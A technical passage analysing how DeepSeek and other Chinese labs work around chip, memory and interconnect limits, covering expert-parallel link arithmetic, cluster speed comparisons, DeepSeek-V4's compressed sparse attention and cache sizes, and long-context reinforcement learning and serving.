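Suppose a chip sends one token to one expert on another chip. The token is a list of h numbers, and the expert consists of three matrices of size h × d, where d is the expert's inner width. Each matrix takes 2hd FLOP, so the expert does 6hd FLOP in total. The token travels out in 8-bit numbers, at one byte each, and the result comes back in 16-bit numbers, at two bytes each, so the links carry 3h bytes. The arithmetic per byte is then

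6hd / 3h = 2d

The size of the token cancels out. V4-Pro's experts have an inner width of 3,072, so each byte transferred comes with 6,144 FLOP of computation. If C is a chip's arithmetic speed and B is its link speed in one direction, computation can completely hide the transfer as long as C/B is at most 6,144 FLOP per byte. Each GB/s of link speed is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second.

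The next table applies the rule at the chips' rated 8-bit speeds, with link speeds in one direction.

| Connection | Arithmetic speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | FLOP per byte | Within 6,144? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, same server | 1,979 | 450 | 4,400 | yes |
| H800, same server | 1,979 | 200 | 9,900 | no |
| GB300, same rack | 5,000 | 900 | 5,600 | yes |
| H100 or H800, between servers | 1,979 | 50 | 39,600 | no |
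| GB300, between racks | 5,000 | 100 | 50,000 | no |

The H800 fails the rule at its rated speed, but no chip trains that fast. Within a server, it meets the rule whenever it runs below 62% of its rated speed. That threshold drops to 50% if NVLink delivers only about 160 of its 200 GB/s, which is the most Zhao and colleagues could get in practice. During V3's training, the chips averaged about a fifth of their rated 8-bit speed, so the slower NVLink was less of a handicap than one would expect from the specifications.

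The network between servers is a more serious problem. Over a 50 GB/s connection, the rule holds only if the chip runs below 16% of its rated speed. A model the size of V4-Pro has to use this network on H800s, because its 1.6 trillion parameters don't fit in the 640 GB of memory in a single server. In a GB300 rack, fast links connect 72 chips with a total of about 20,000 GB of memory, so all the experts can fit within that group. For models of this type, the larger group probably matters more than the faster links.

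DeepSeek-AI designed V3 to send less data over the slow network. It divided the experts among eight servers and allowed each token to use experts on at most four of them. If a token needed several experts on one server, it crossed the network once, and NVLink then distributed it within the server. This at least halved the worst-case traffic on the slow network. It also took effort to implement, and moving the data occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800.

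V4 no longer limits the number of servers. Its software splits the experts into small groups and computes one group while the tokens for the next are being sent. DeepSeek-AI tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips and reports that, in general use, models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with software that transfers data and computes separately.

DeepSeek-AI concludes from the rule that chip makers gain little by making links faster once they are fast enough to hide the transfer. This holds when a chip has many tokens to process. In text generation, each chip handles only a few tokens at a time, so the transfer can limit speed. Zhao and colleagues calculated that exchanging 32 tokens per chip takes 121 microseconds over a 50 GB/s network but only 6.7 microseconds over the fast links of a 72-chip Nvidia rack. For V3, this would raise the theoretical maximum from 67 to about 1,200 tokens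 per second for each user, though real systems are slower. Faster generation would also speed up reinforcement learning.

### Links and long sequences

The same kind of calculation works for context parallelism. In ring attention on the 8-billion-parameter model, a chip does about 2 FLOP per received byte for every token it holds. At its rated 16-bit speed, an H800 does about 20,000 FLOP in the time one byte takes to cross the network between servers. Computation can therefore hide the exchange once each chip holds about 10,000 tokens, so a developer could spread a million-token text over 100 chips.

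So slow links are less of an obstacle to splitting a long text than to exchanging tokens between experts. However, the software has to exchange data while the chips are computing, and in the million-token test by Fan and colleagues it hardly did so. Newer forms of attention also require much less arithmetic, which leaves less computing time to overlap with the exchange, although most of them also have less data to send.

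In Nvidia's test, a sequence of 256K tokens occupied 32 GB300s in one rack and used about 9,300 GB of their memory, including their shares of the model. The same amount of memory on H800s would be spread over 15 servers, which would have to exchange data over the network. A developer with H800s would therefore need the previous section's memory-saving methods at much shorter sequence lengths than one with GB300s.

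### Huawei's linked racks

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips through a network Huawei designed, the Unified Bus. Together, the chips have a rated 16-bit speed of about 289,000 trillion FLOP per second, 49,000 GB of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 1,230 TB/s. A rack of 72 GB300s has 180,000 trillion FLOP per second, 20,000 GB and 576 TB/s. The Huawei system leads on all three measures but uses more than five times as many chips.

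Large language models can make good use of such a system, since they run on many chips anyway. Blablová and Rahman put the bandwidth of its link, the Unified Bus, at less than half that of NVLink. But the 910C needs less link bandwidth because its arithmetic is slower. At its rated 16-bit speed and 270 GB/s, it does about 2,800 FLOP per byte, well within DeepSeek's rule.

Software has held Huawei's chips back more than their specifications have. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that developers found Huawei's programming tools unstable and poorly documented, and that many of them used Ascend chips to run models but kept Nvidia chips for training. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is a later exception. Huawei has announced a system that links 8,192 of its 950DT chips, with a combined 8-bit speed of about 8 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP). The 12,288 GB300s in Nvidia's largest test have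 a combined rated speed of 61 exaFLOP per second.

### One training run on two clusters

How much time do newer chips and larger clusters save together? DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a good example because DeepSeek-AI has published the numbers. The model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This comparison is between the cluster that trained V3, at the speed calculated above, and a larger one of Nvidia's. Fan and colleagues ran their 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s in the larger cluster, with 8K-token sequences, and measured 13.0 exaFLOP per second.

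| | 2,048 H800s | 12,288 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 343 | 1,060 |
| Speed of the cluster (exaFLOP/s) | 0.70 | 13.0 |
| Time for 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 days | 9 days |

The larger cluster is about 18.5 times as fast because it has 6 times as many chips and each chip is 3.1 times as fast. More of the speedup comes from the number of chips than from their generation.

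This is a rough comparison of two kinds of hardware. DeepSeek-AI did not train V4-Pro on the V3 cluster, and Nvidia measured the speed of its cluster with a different model. The formula also leaves out attention, which makes the gap between the chips look a little too large. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 when they include attention and some smaller items, compared with 222 billion from the formula. On that basis, each H800 ran at 385 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia's measurement also includes attention, so the fairer ratio is 2.75 per chip and 16.5 overall.

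Fan and colleagues also used 256 GB300s to test versions of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V3 with about half of their layers. The shortened V4-Pro ran at 944 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, 2.45 times the speed of the H800s with V3. The shortened V3 processed 8,862 tokens per second on each chip. The full V3 would process roughly half as many, about 2.8 times the 1,540 tokens per second that DeepSeek-AI achieved on an H800. Nvidia advertises threefold faster training for this generation on its developer page *Blackwell Ultra*. A speedup of 2.5 to 3 times per chip therefore seems realistic.

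Some of this comes from software. With an older way of dividing the work among the chips, the cut-down V4-Pro reached only 743 trillion FLOP per second on the same GB300s. Nvidia has published the code for the faster method, but the method works best with large groups of chips on fast links, which H800 servers don't have.

The nine-day figure also depends on added chips continuing to speed up training. When Fan and colleagues went from 4,096 to 12,288 chips and kept the work per chip constant, the speed per chip fell by only 2%. But this required tripling the tokens in each training step to about 100 million, compared with about 63 million for V3. When they doubled the number of chips without enlarging the step, each chip became 8% slower. Beyond a certain step size, a model learns less per token, so a developer can't shorten a run indefinitely by adding chips.

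### Replacing new chips with more old ones

At the speeds in the table, matching 12,288 GB300s would take about 38,000 H800s. This is possible in principle, but expensive. If a GB300 is 2.5 to 3 times as fast as an H800, SemiAnalysis' figures for the H100, which should be close to those for the H800, imply that the older chips would use about 1.6 to 1.9 times as much electricity for the same work. At the hourly costs of the largest cloud companies, they would also cost about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much to run.

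The network also costs more per chip in a larger cluster. DeepSeek-AI designed the network for V3 with two layers of switches, which can connect up to 16,384 chips at an estimated cost of $4,390 per chip. A larger cluster needs a third layer, which raises the estimate to $7,500 per chip.

DeepSeek-AI had a network design for eight times as many chips as its cluster used, but it lacked the chips. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster at just over two thousand.

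### What the saved time is worth

Shorter training runs most directly allow a developer to try more things. DeepSeek-AI tests its ideas on small models first because full-size trials would cost too much. It tested V3's 8-bit training method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, then did a single full-size run. Some problems appear only at full size. A developer that needs nine days for a run can find such a problem, fix it and start again within a month, whereas one failed run on the smaller cluster can take up most of six months.

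Hardware failures are also easier to handle. Their number grows with the number of chips and the length of the run. In the example, the large cluster uses about 106,000 chip-days and the small one 328,000, so if the chips are equally reliable, the large cluster has a third as many failures in total. But they come six times as often, and each can stop six times as many chips, so the owner of a large cluster needs software that saves progress often and restarts quickly. Unnoticed failures are harder to deal with. Zhao and colleagues warn that chips sometimes make calculation errors that their built-in checks miss, and that these can spread through a long run and damage the model.

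Training speed also affects how up to date a model is at release. A developer that trains for 160 days has to settle the model's design about five months before the run ends, and then still has to teach the model to follow instructions and work as an agent. Anything researchers learn in the meantime has to wait for the next model.

The larger cluster has 24 times as many chips as Nvidia used in its million-token test. If the speed per chip held up, the long-sequence stage would take about ten hours for 100 billion tokens instead of ten days. The developer could then compare several mixtures of long texts, or several ways of lengthening the sequences, before choosing one.

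Companies with large clusters rarely use them just to finish training sooner. They can also train for the same 160 days and use 18.5 times as much computation. If they divide the increase evenly between model size and data, the model can have about four times as many active parameters and train on about four times as many tokens.

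## Attention designs that make long context cheaper

A developer that can't buy better chips can still change the model so that long texts need less memory and computation. Chinese laboratories have done this mainly by redesigning attention. Some of their designs store smaller keys and values, some read only part of the text for each new token, and some replace attention in most layers with a memory of fixed size. DeepSeek-V4 reduces both the amount stored and the amount read.

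### Storing smaller keys and values

In the original form of attention, every head stores its own key and value for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each. If each head kept a key and a value of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, this cache would take 61 × 128 × 256 × 2 bytes, or about 4 MB per token. A million tokens would fill 4,000 GB, the entire HBM of 50 H100s.

In 2023, Google researchers introduced grouped-query attention, in which heads within a group share keys and values. With eight groups, the cache in the example shrinks to a sixteenth of its original size, which matches the 250 KB per token of DeepSeek's baseline. The model can still look up any earlier token, but all the heads in a group have to search by the same keys. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, an Alibaba survey of 59 model releases, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found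 that the method is still widely used.

DeepSeek shrank the cache further in 2024 with multi-head latent attention (MLA). Each layer compresses a token into one list of 512 numbers, called the latent, from which every head can derive its own key and value. Another 64 numbers record the token's position. V3 has 61 layers and stores each number in 2 bytes, so its cache takes 61 × 576 × 2 bytes, or about 70 KB, per token.

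The chip does not even have to rebuild the keys. If c is a token's latent and W the matrix that turns it into the key for one head, the match with a query q is

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

so the system can multiply the query by the matrix once and compare the result with the latents directly. But these comparisons involve longer lists. A head handles 576 numbers per token to find the match and 512 to mix in the value, instead of 128 and 128, which makes about four times as much arithmetic. MLA saves memory at the expense of arithmetic, so it is a poor fit for the H20, which has fast memory and slow arithmetic. Other Chinese developers adopted it all the same, among them Moonshot AI for Kimi K3 and Meituan for its earlier LongCat models.

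### Reading a selection of the text

MLA makes each token's entry smaller, but as Sebastian Raschka points out, it still keeps one entry per token. The model compares every new token with all of these entries. At a million tokens, V3's attention would need about 17 trillion FLOP per generated token, compared with 74 billion for its active parameters.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced in the experimental model V3.2-Exp in September 2025, adds a small scoring network called the lightning indexer. For the current token t, the indexer gives each earlier token s the score

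I(t, s) = Σ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is a short key that the indexer stores for token s, the qⱼ are 64 short queries computed from token t, and the weights wⱼ determine how much each query counts. V3.2 picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs the full attention, with all its heads, only on those.

This roughly halved the cost of running the model on long sequences, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek takes aim at GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with latest AI models*, and DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half. The attention itself now scales linearly with the length of the input, since each token attends to a fixed number of others. The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so its work grows with the square of the length, though each comparison takes far less computation than in the attention. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, a newsletter article, describes the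 processing as scaling linearly, which is true only of the attention.

Selection does not shrink the cache. The indexer might select any earlier token for a later one, so the system has to keep the cache entries for all of them, plus the indexer's keys. Selection also introduces a new kind of error. Standard attention gives every token at least a little weight, but if the indexer scores an important passage too low, the layer leaves that passage out of its computation entirely.

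### Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. Each head keeps a single matrix S and adds every new token to it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

To read from the matrix, the model multiplies it by a query, which gives

qₜᵀSₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ

The result is again a mix of earlier values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, the matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The matrix stays that size however long the text is.

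But stored tokens can interfere with one another. At most 128 keys of this length can be orthogonal, meaning completely distinct. With more tokens than that, the keys overlap, and a query for one token also retrieves parts of others. Newer versions such as Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba has used since Qwen3-Next, and Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) use the space better by removing what the matrix already holds under a key before writing the new value, and by letting old content fade. They still can't look up an individual earlier token exactly.

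Developers therefore keep some ordinary attention layers. Kimi K3 has one MLA layer for every three KDA layers, and several Qwen models also use a three-to-one ratio. Since only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text, the cache is about 75% smaller than if every layer used ordinary attention.

MiniMax first built such hybrids, then went back to grouped-query attention in every layer, and has since moved to sparse attention, according to Tan and colleagues. MiniMax was short of chips throughout, so savings alone evidently did not determine its choice of design. One possible reason is that the loss of ability is hard to detect. Earlier research cited in the survey found that a model can predict text well on average and still be much worse at recalling specific items. In September 2026, each of the eleven strong open models that Tan and colleagues compared still had some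 layers that could look up individual tokens or small groups of them.

### DeepSeek-V4's two kinds of layer

DeepSeek-V4 also shortens the list of entries by merging neighbouring tokens. It does this in two types of layer, which alternate through most of the model.

Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. Each number is a weighted average drawn from those four tokens and the four before them, and the model learns how to set the weights. An indexer like V3.2's then scores the entries, and V4-Pro attends to the 1,024 with the highest scores, which stand for about 4,100 tokens.

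Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough that the model can attend to all of them without an indexer. The model gets a coarse view of the whole text from HCA layers and a finer view of selected places from CSA layers.

Both types also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed. A token can only use merged entries whose tokens all come before it, because the model must not have access to later tokens when it learns to predict them. Without the uncompressed window, a token in an HCA layer could miss up to 127 of the tokens just before it, which usually matter most.

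V4 uses one list of numbers as both key and value, shared across all heads. This halves the memory, according to vLLM, the project behind a widely used program for running models. But keys carry information about position, which would end up in the output too, so V4 has to correct for it after the attention step.

### The cache at a million tokens

These dimensions determine the size of V4-Pro's cache. Of the 512 numbers in an entry, 64 encode the position and take two bytes each. The other 448 take one byte each, so an entry takes 576 bytes. According to the Hugging Face post *DeepSeek-V4*, the first two of the 61 layers are HCA and the rest alternate, which makes 30 CSA and 31 HCA layers.

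| Stored item | Layers | Entries per layer | Bytes per entry | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA entries | 30 | 250,000 | 576 | 4.32 |
| CSA indexer keys | 30 | 250,000 | 64 | 0.48 |
| HCA entries | 31 | 7,800 | 576 | 0.14 |
| Sliding windows | 61 | 128 | 576 | less than 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 4.95 |

This is 2% of the 250 GB baseline, as DeepSeek-AI reports. The CSA entries make up almost 90% of the total, and the HCA layers take up hardly any memory.

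The chip reads even less than it stores. For each new token, it reads the indexer keys, the HCA entries and the selected CSA entries, about 0.64 GB in total. With grouped-query attention, it would have to read all 250 GB. Memory bandwidth, one of the weaker points of Huawei's chips, therefore matters much less for reading the cache of a model like V4.

DeepSeek-AI also compares V4-Pro with V3.2 and puts its cache at 10% of the older model's and its arithmetic per generated token at 27%. Both figures are calculations, since V3.2 accepts only 128,000 tokens. A rough count at a million tokens shows where the arithmetic goes:

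| Billion FLOP per generated token | V3, attending to every token | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 74 | 74 | 98 |
| Indexer | – | 1,000 | 123 |
| Attention | 17,000 | 35 | 74 |
| Total | 17,100 | 1,110 | 295 |

In V3.2, the attention itself took little computation, and the indexer accounted for 90% of the total. V4-Pro's indexer scores a quarter as many entries and runs in only half of the layers, which cuts its computation to an eighth. It also uses 4-bit numbers, which suitable chips process faster.

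V4-Pro's advantage over V3.2 grows with context length. By the same count, V4-Pro needs 56% as much arithmetic as V3.2 at 128,000 tokens. At a few thousand tokens, the two need about the same amount, so the new design helps little with short chatbot questions.

### How DeepSeek trains a model to select

A model can't easily learn to select entries from the start, because an untrained indexer picks them more or less at random and the attention layers can't learn much from a random sample. DeepSeek-AI therefore trained V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, with dense attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens. When the sequences reached 64K tokens, it trained the indexer briefly, then used sparse attention for the rest of the run. V4-Pro followed the same steps with a longer dense stage.

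This schedule implies that most of V4-Flash's pre-training used sequences of 64K tokens or more. In a model with V4-Pro's active parameters, 61 layers and 128 heads of the usual size, ordinary attention on 64K-token sequences would take about 1.3 times as much arithmetic as multiplying by the parameters. With V4's design, attention takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as multiplying by the parameters.

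The difference is even larger at a million tokens, where ordinary attention would take about 20 times as much arithmetic as the parameters, while V4-Pro's attention takes about the same amount as the parameters. Training V4-Pro on a token in a million-token sequence therefore takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as training it on a token in a short sequence. The long-context stage still needs many chips to hold the model and the activations, but it uses much less of their time than it would with ordinary attention.

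Context parallelism also moves less data. For a million tokens, the merged entries of one CSA layer take up about 256 MB at 16-bit precision, compared with about 4 GB for the keys and values of the same layer with grouped-query attention. The reduction helps considerably in a cluster with a slow network between servers.

### What the savings cost

V4 can reach a token more than 128 places back only through merged entries, which average several tokens and lose some detail about each. Exact wording, long numbers and variable names are probably the hardest things to recover. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model finds planted items reliably in up to 128,000 tokens and visibly less well beyond that. It is unclear how much of the decline comes from compression, because other models also get worse with length. DeepSeek-AI's comparison with V3.2 doesn't isolate the effect of compression either, because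 the two models also differ in size, training text and training method.

Training was unstable as well. The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, sometimes jumped. Going back to an earlier state of the model helped for a while, but the jumps returned. DeepSeek-AI traced them to extreme values in the expert layers and found that the router, which chooses the experts for each token, seemed to make these values worse.

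DeepSeek-AI used two remedies. The first, which it calls anticipatory routing, chooses the experts for a batch of text in advance, using the router's parameters from some steps earlier. This keeps the router and the rest of the model from driving each other to extremes. It makes training about 20% slower, so the system turns it on only after the loss jumps and turns it off later. The second remedy caps certain values inside the experts at 10. DeepSeek-AI says that both work but that it does not really understand why.

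These problems may have little to do with attention. The extreme values appeared in the experts, and V4 also introduced new connections between layers and a new method of updating the parameters. DeepSeek-AI says the attention design helps stability because it makes queries and entries easy to normalise, which keeps the attention scores from growing out of control.

The engineering became harder. Software for serving models is usually built for models in which every layer stores the same amount per token. V4 has CSA entries, HCA entries, indexer keys and sliding windows, all with different sizes and rules, plus a buffer for tokens that don't yet fill a group. In training, a group of four tokens may straddle two chips, so each chip must pass its last few tokens to its neighbour before compressing its own. DeepSeek-AI also wrote special kernels to combine most of the hundreds of small operations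 that the design would otherwise have run as. It concedes that the architecture is "relatively complex" because it kept many parts that had worked in early tests.

A company needs good engineers to do this, and they have to write more kernels for each new type of chip. But DeepSeek publishes its code, so others can reuse much of the work. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention.

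### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek replaced much of this design within five months. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model released in September that drops HCA and uses a simplified CSA in 38 of its 40 layers. The other two layers use only sliding-window attention.

The main new idea is to share cache entries between layers. Some layers store new entries and select from them. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own selection, and the rest reuse both the entries and the selection. DeepSeek-AI also stores the entries as 4-bit numbers, which it says causes marginal losses in performance. The cache shrinks to 890 bytes per token.

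| Model | Main way of saving memory | Cache for a million tokens (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | grouped-query attention | 389 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent attention | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | latent attention, mostly 8-bit | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | merged tokens | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | merged tokens, fewer layers | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | entries shared between layers, 4-bit | 0.9 |

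The figure for V1 follows from DeepSeek-AI's statement that the cache has shrunk 437-fold since that model. The figures for V3 to V4-Flash come from the models' dimensions. Most of the older models accepted far fewer tokens, so the table compares designs rather than actual use.

V4.1-Flash also needs less computation to read prompts. The upper 20 layers compute their stored entries from the output of layer 20, so most of the prompt only needs to pass through the lower half of the model. This almost halves the computation needed to read a prompt, which is useful for agents because they read far more than they write. In the upper half, later indexers search only the candidates that an earlier indexer picked. As a result, increasing the context from 4K to a million tokens raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter.

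DeepSeek-AI trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the beginning, on sequences of 64K tokens and without a dense stage. The method therefore does not always require the careful start that V4 needed. DeepSeek (2026) was confident enough in the result to announce that V4.1-Flash would handle all requests for the much larger V4-Pro from 14 September until a V4.1-Pro is ready.

### Other models released since June 2026

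Other developers have not settled on DeepSeek's approach. The table lists some of the open models that Tan and colleagues compared, and the share of each model's layers whose cache grows with the text.

| Model | Released (2026) | Attention | Layers with a growing cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | June | 3 dense layers, 57 sparse | all |
| Kimi K3 | July | 3 linear layers to 1 latent | a quarter |
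| Qwen3.8-2.4T | August | 3 linear layers to 1 grouped-query | a quarter |
| GLM-5.3 | August | latent and sparse, with shared selections | all |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 34 linear layers, 11 sparse | 11 of 45 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September | 60 sliding-window layers, 10 grouped-query | 10 of 70 |
| K2-Horizon | September | grouped-query | all |

Xiaomi's MiMo uses the simplest of the efficient designs. Six out of seven layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the rest attend to the whole context. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, the model trained on Chinese chips, uses sparse attention in which several layers share one selection of tokens.

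Of the releases the survey could classify, hybrids of different layer types made up 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 in 2026. According to the survey, a model's quality should not be credited to any of these designs, since size and training matter too. K2-Horizon made the list with plain grouped-query attention, so a developer can evidently build a strong model without the newer methods if it can pay for the memory.

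### Did the chip shortage lead to these designs?

It is tempting to see the designs as a response to US export rules. DeepSeek's savings are greatest where its hardware is weakest, in memory and in the links between servers, and its engineers have said that regulation limited the size of V3's cluster. The press often makes the connection. Jiang (2026), in *Faster AI, lower costs*, reported on DSpark, DeepSeek's method for generating text up to 85% faster, as a way to ease the strain on chips and as part of China's effort to overcome US restrictions. (DSpark drafts several tokens at a time and then checks them. It does not change attention.)

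DeepSeek-AI gives more ordinary reasons. In its introduction, *DeepSeek-V4* describes the computing resources attention requires as an obstacle to longer reasoning and longer agent tasks. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites the capacity of HBM and solid-state drives, the bandwidth between them, and the cost of serving agents. Neither introduction mentions export rules. A company may have political reasons to leave them out, but any company that serves agents faces these constraints, even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek also notes that charges for reading from the cache often make up a large share of what customers pay to run agents. A smaller cache lets DeepSeek lower its prices, so it has a commercial reason to shrink the cache regardless of export rules.

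American researchers have worked on the same problem for years, and some of their work predates the first chip restrictions of October 2022. In 2019, a Google researcher proposed that all attention heads share one key and value, and V4 still does this. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites several American hybrids, including Griffin and RecurrentGemma from Google, Samba from Microsoft and Nemotron-H from Nvidia. Even Nvidia, which is not short of chips, uses linear attention in some layers of its 2-trillion-parameter test model. DeepSeek has also borrowed from abroad. It cites OpenAI for the cap on values in the experts and for a detail of V4's attention. V4.1-Flash also reads prompts with less computation, using a method based on YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University.

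OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their current models, so nobody outside these companies can say whether those models are less efficient than DeepSeek's. Ten of the eleven open models in the survey's comparison are Chinese, but this reflects who releases weights and doesn't show who has the most efficient attention.

A shortage of chips probably made Chinese developers push harder and accept more complexity, but it is unlikely to have inspired the designs. MiniMax returned to full attention during the shortage, which it would not have done if scarcity alone drove the choice. Demand from agents would have made a large cache expensive in any country, but Chinese companies had less memory to spare and had to deal with the problem sooner.

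## Reinforcement learning and serving at long context

After pre-training, a developer can no longer make up for a shortage of chips simply by waiting longer. In pre-training, the whole text is known in advance, so the chips can work on all its tokens at once, and a smaller cluster takes longer to finish. In reinforcement learning and serving, the model generates text, and it can't compute a token until it has chosen the one before. Customers also expect answers within seconds or minutes, and their requests tend to come at the same hours.

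### Why long attempts leave chips idle

DeepSeek-AI trains V4 by having it attempt each task several times and scoring each attempt against the others, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The developer therefore can't score any of them until the slowest has finished. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 attempts, of which 990 take 20,000 tokens and 10 take 400,000. At 100 tokens per second, the short ones finish in just over three minutes and the long ones in 67, so the cluster spends 95% of the time working only on the 10 long attempts. The developer can start the next batch on the idle chips, but then some of the attempts come from an outdated version of the model.

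LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, a blog post from the group behind the serving software SGLang, shows that a single attempt uses very little of the hardware's computing power. With one request at a time, V4-Pro generated 199 tokens per second on eight B200s. The speed dropped only to 180 when the context grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens, so V4's compressed cache does limit the slowdown at long context. But each token takes about 98 billion FLOP for the active parameters, so generating 199 tokens per second uses only about 20 trillion of the 36,000 trillion FLOP per second that the eight chips are rated for.

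Large batches do much better because the server reads the parameters from memory once and uses them for many attempts. Memory bandwidth then limits the speed, but with a single attempt even the bandwidth goes largely unused. The eight chips could read V4-Pro's active parameters well over 1,000 times a second, but LMSYS found that with small batches, the delay in starting many small operations one after another begins to take up most of the time.

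DeepSeek's software for overlapping computation with data transfer helps most when only a few long attempts remain in a batch, as often happens in reinforcement learning. It made such work up to 1.96 times as fast, compared with 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast for general use on Nvidia and Huawei chips. The software combines the whole expert layer into a single kernel, so there are fewer separate operations to start. DeepSeek has published the version for Nvidia chips.

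More chips let a developer run more attempts in parallel, but they hardly speed up the longest one. Speeding that up requires faster memory and faster links, which the export rules and the HBM shortage make hard to get in China. American developers also have to wait for their slowest attempts, but they can run many more experiments in the meantime.

### DeepSeek's system for million-token attempts

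An attempt that runs for an hour or more is likely to be interrupted. DeepSeek-AI's scheduler can stop any task at any moment to free chips for more urgent work, and hardware in a large cluster fails regularly. The generation system therefore logs each token as soon as the model produces it. When the scheduler stops a task, the system also saves the KV cache and later continues from the same token. After a hardware failure, it rebuilds the cache by having the model reread the logged tokens, which is much faster than regenerating them.

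Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would waste chip time and distort the training. If interruptions come once an hour on average, a ten-minute attempt has an 85% chance of finishing uninterrupted, and a two-hour attempt has a 14% chance. Short attempts would finish more often, so the model would learn to keep its answers short, which would be a serious flaw in a model meant for long tasks.

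The agents' programs run in sandboxes, isolated environments on ordinary computers. A single DeepSeek installation manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Each sandbox keeps a record of every command and its result. When an interrupted task resumes, the system replays the recorded results instead of running the commands again, because repeating some commands, such as one that adds a line to a file, would leave the sandbox in the wrong state.

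The training system then has to load finished attempts of up to a million tokens without filling its memory. DeepSeek-AI separates a short description of each attempt from the bulky data recorded for every token. The system loads the descriptions for the whole batch and uses them to shuffle the attempts and plan how to pack them together. It loads the per-token data only when a small group of attempts needs it. All GPUs in a server share one copy of this data, and the system deletes it right after use.

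In the last stage, DeepSeek-AI merges more than ten specialist models into one. The final model generates its own attempts and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for every possible next token. V4's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so at two bytes per score, one specialist's scores for a million-token attempt would take up 259 GB. Instead, the system stores the 7,168 numbers from which the specialist computes its scores for each token. These numbers take up 14 GB, and the system recomputes the scores from them when needed.

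Smaller groups can also do reinforcement learning on these models. LMSYS trained V4-Flash on 32 GB300s, and the model's scores on maths problems rose steadily. However, its attempts were at most 4,096 tokens long, about 1/250 of its context window.

### How many users fit on one server

In serving, arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads the prompt, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer. V4-Pro needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to read a million-token prompt, using the average amount of attention computation per token across the prompt. Eight B200s would take 28 seconds at a fifth of their rated 8-bit speed, roughly the fraction that the chips in the earlier training examples achieved. At the same fraction, eight of Huawei's Ascend 950PRs, the version meant for reading prompts, would take about two minutes.

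The memory left after loading the model determines how many users a server can handle at once. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* lists the model's expert weights as 4-bit numbers and most of the rest as 8-bit. The experts contain about 1,550 billion parameters, which take up 774 GB plus about 48 GB of scaling factors. The other weights add roughly 50 GB, for a total of about 870 GB.

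The table compares V4-Pro's cache of 5 GB per million tokens to the 250 GB that a model with the same number of layers would need if it used grouped-query attention.

| Eight chips | Total HBM (GB) | Left after weights (GB) | Million-token users at 250 GB | Million-token users at 5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 768 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,024 | 154 | 0 | 30 |
| H200 | 1,128 | 258 | 1 | 51 |
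| Ascend 950DT (announced) | 1,152 | 282 | 1 | 56 |
| B200 | 1,440 | 570 | 2 | 114 |

These are upper limits, because the software needs working memory too. The number of users also depends heavily on how the software divides the model among the chips. All of V4's attention heads share the same cache entries, so if each chip handles some of the heads, each needs a copy of the whole cache. The B200 server would then have room for 14 users instead of 114. Operators can avoid this by giving each chip different users, but then every chip needs its own copy of the attention parameters.

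A small cache makes long contexts affordable to serve. At full memory bandwidth, the B200 server could generate at most about 80 tokens per second for each of 114 users with small caches, or 9,000 in total. With two users and 250 GB caches, it could generate about 110 per second for each, or 220 in total. The highest price DeepSeek has charged for V4-Pro's output is $3.96 per million tokens. At that price, the server would earn up to about $130 an hour with the small caches and about $3 with the large ones.

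V4's indexer selects only a small part of the cache for each new token, so LMSYS saves HBM by keeping the rest in the server's main memory and fetching entries when needed. On two B200s with 200,000-token prompts, this raised V4-Flash's total output up to threefold.

### Keeping old prompts on disk

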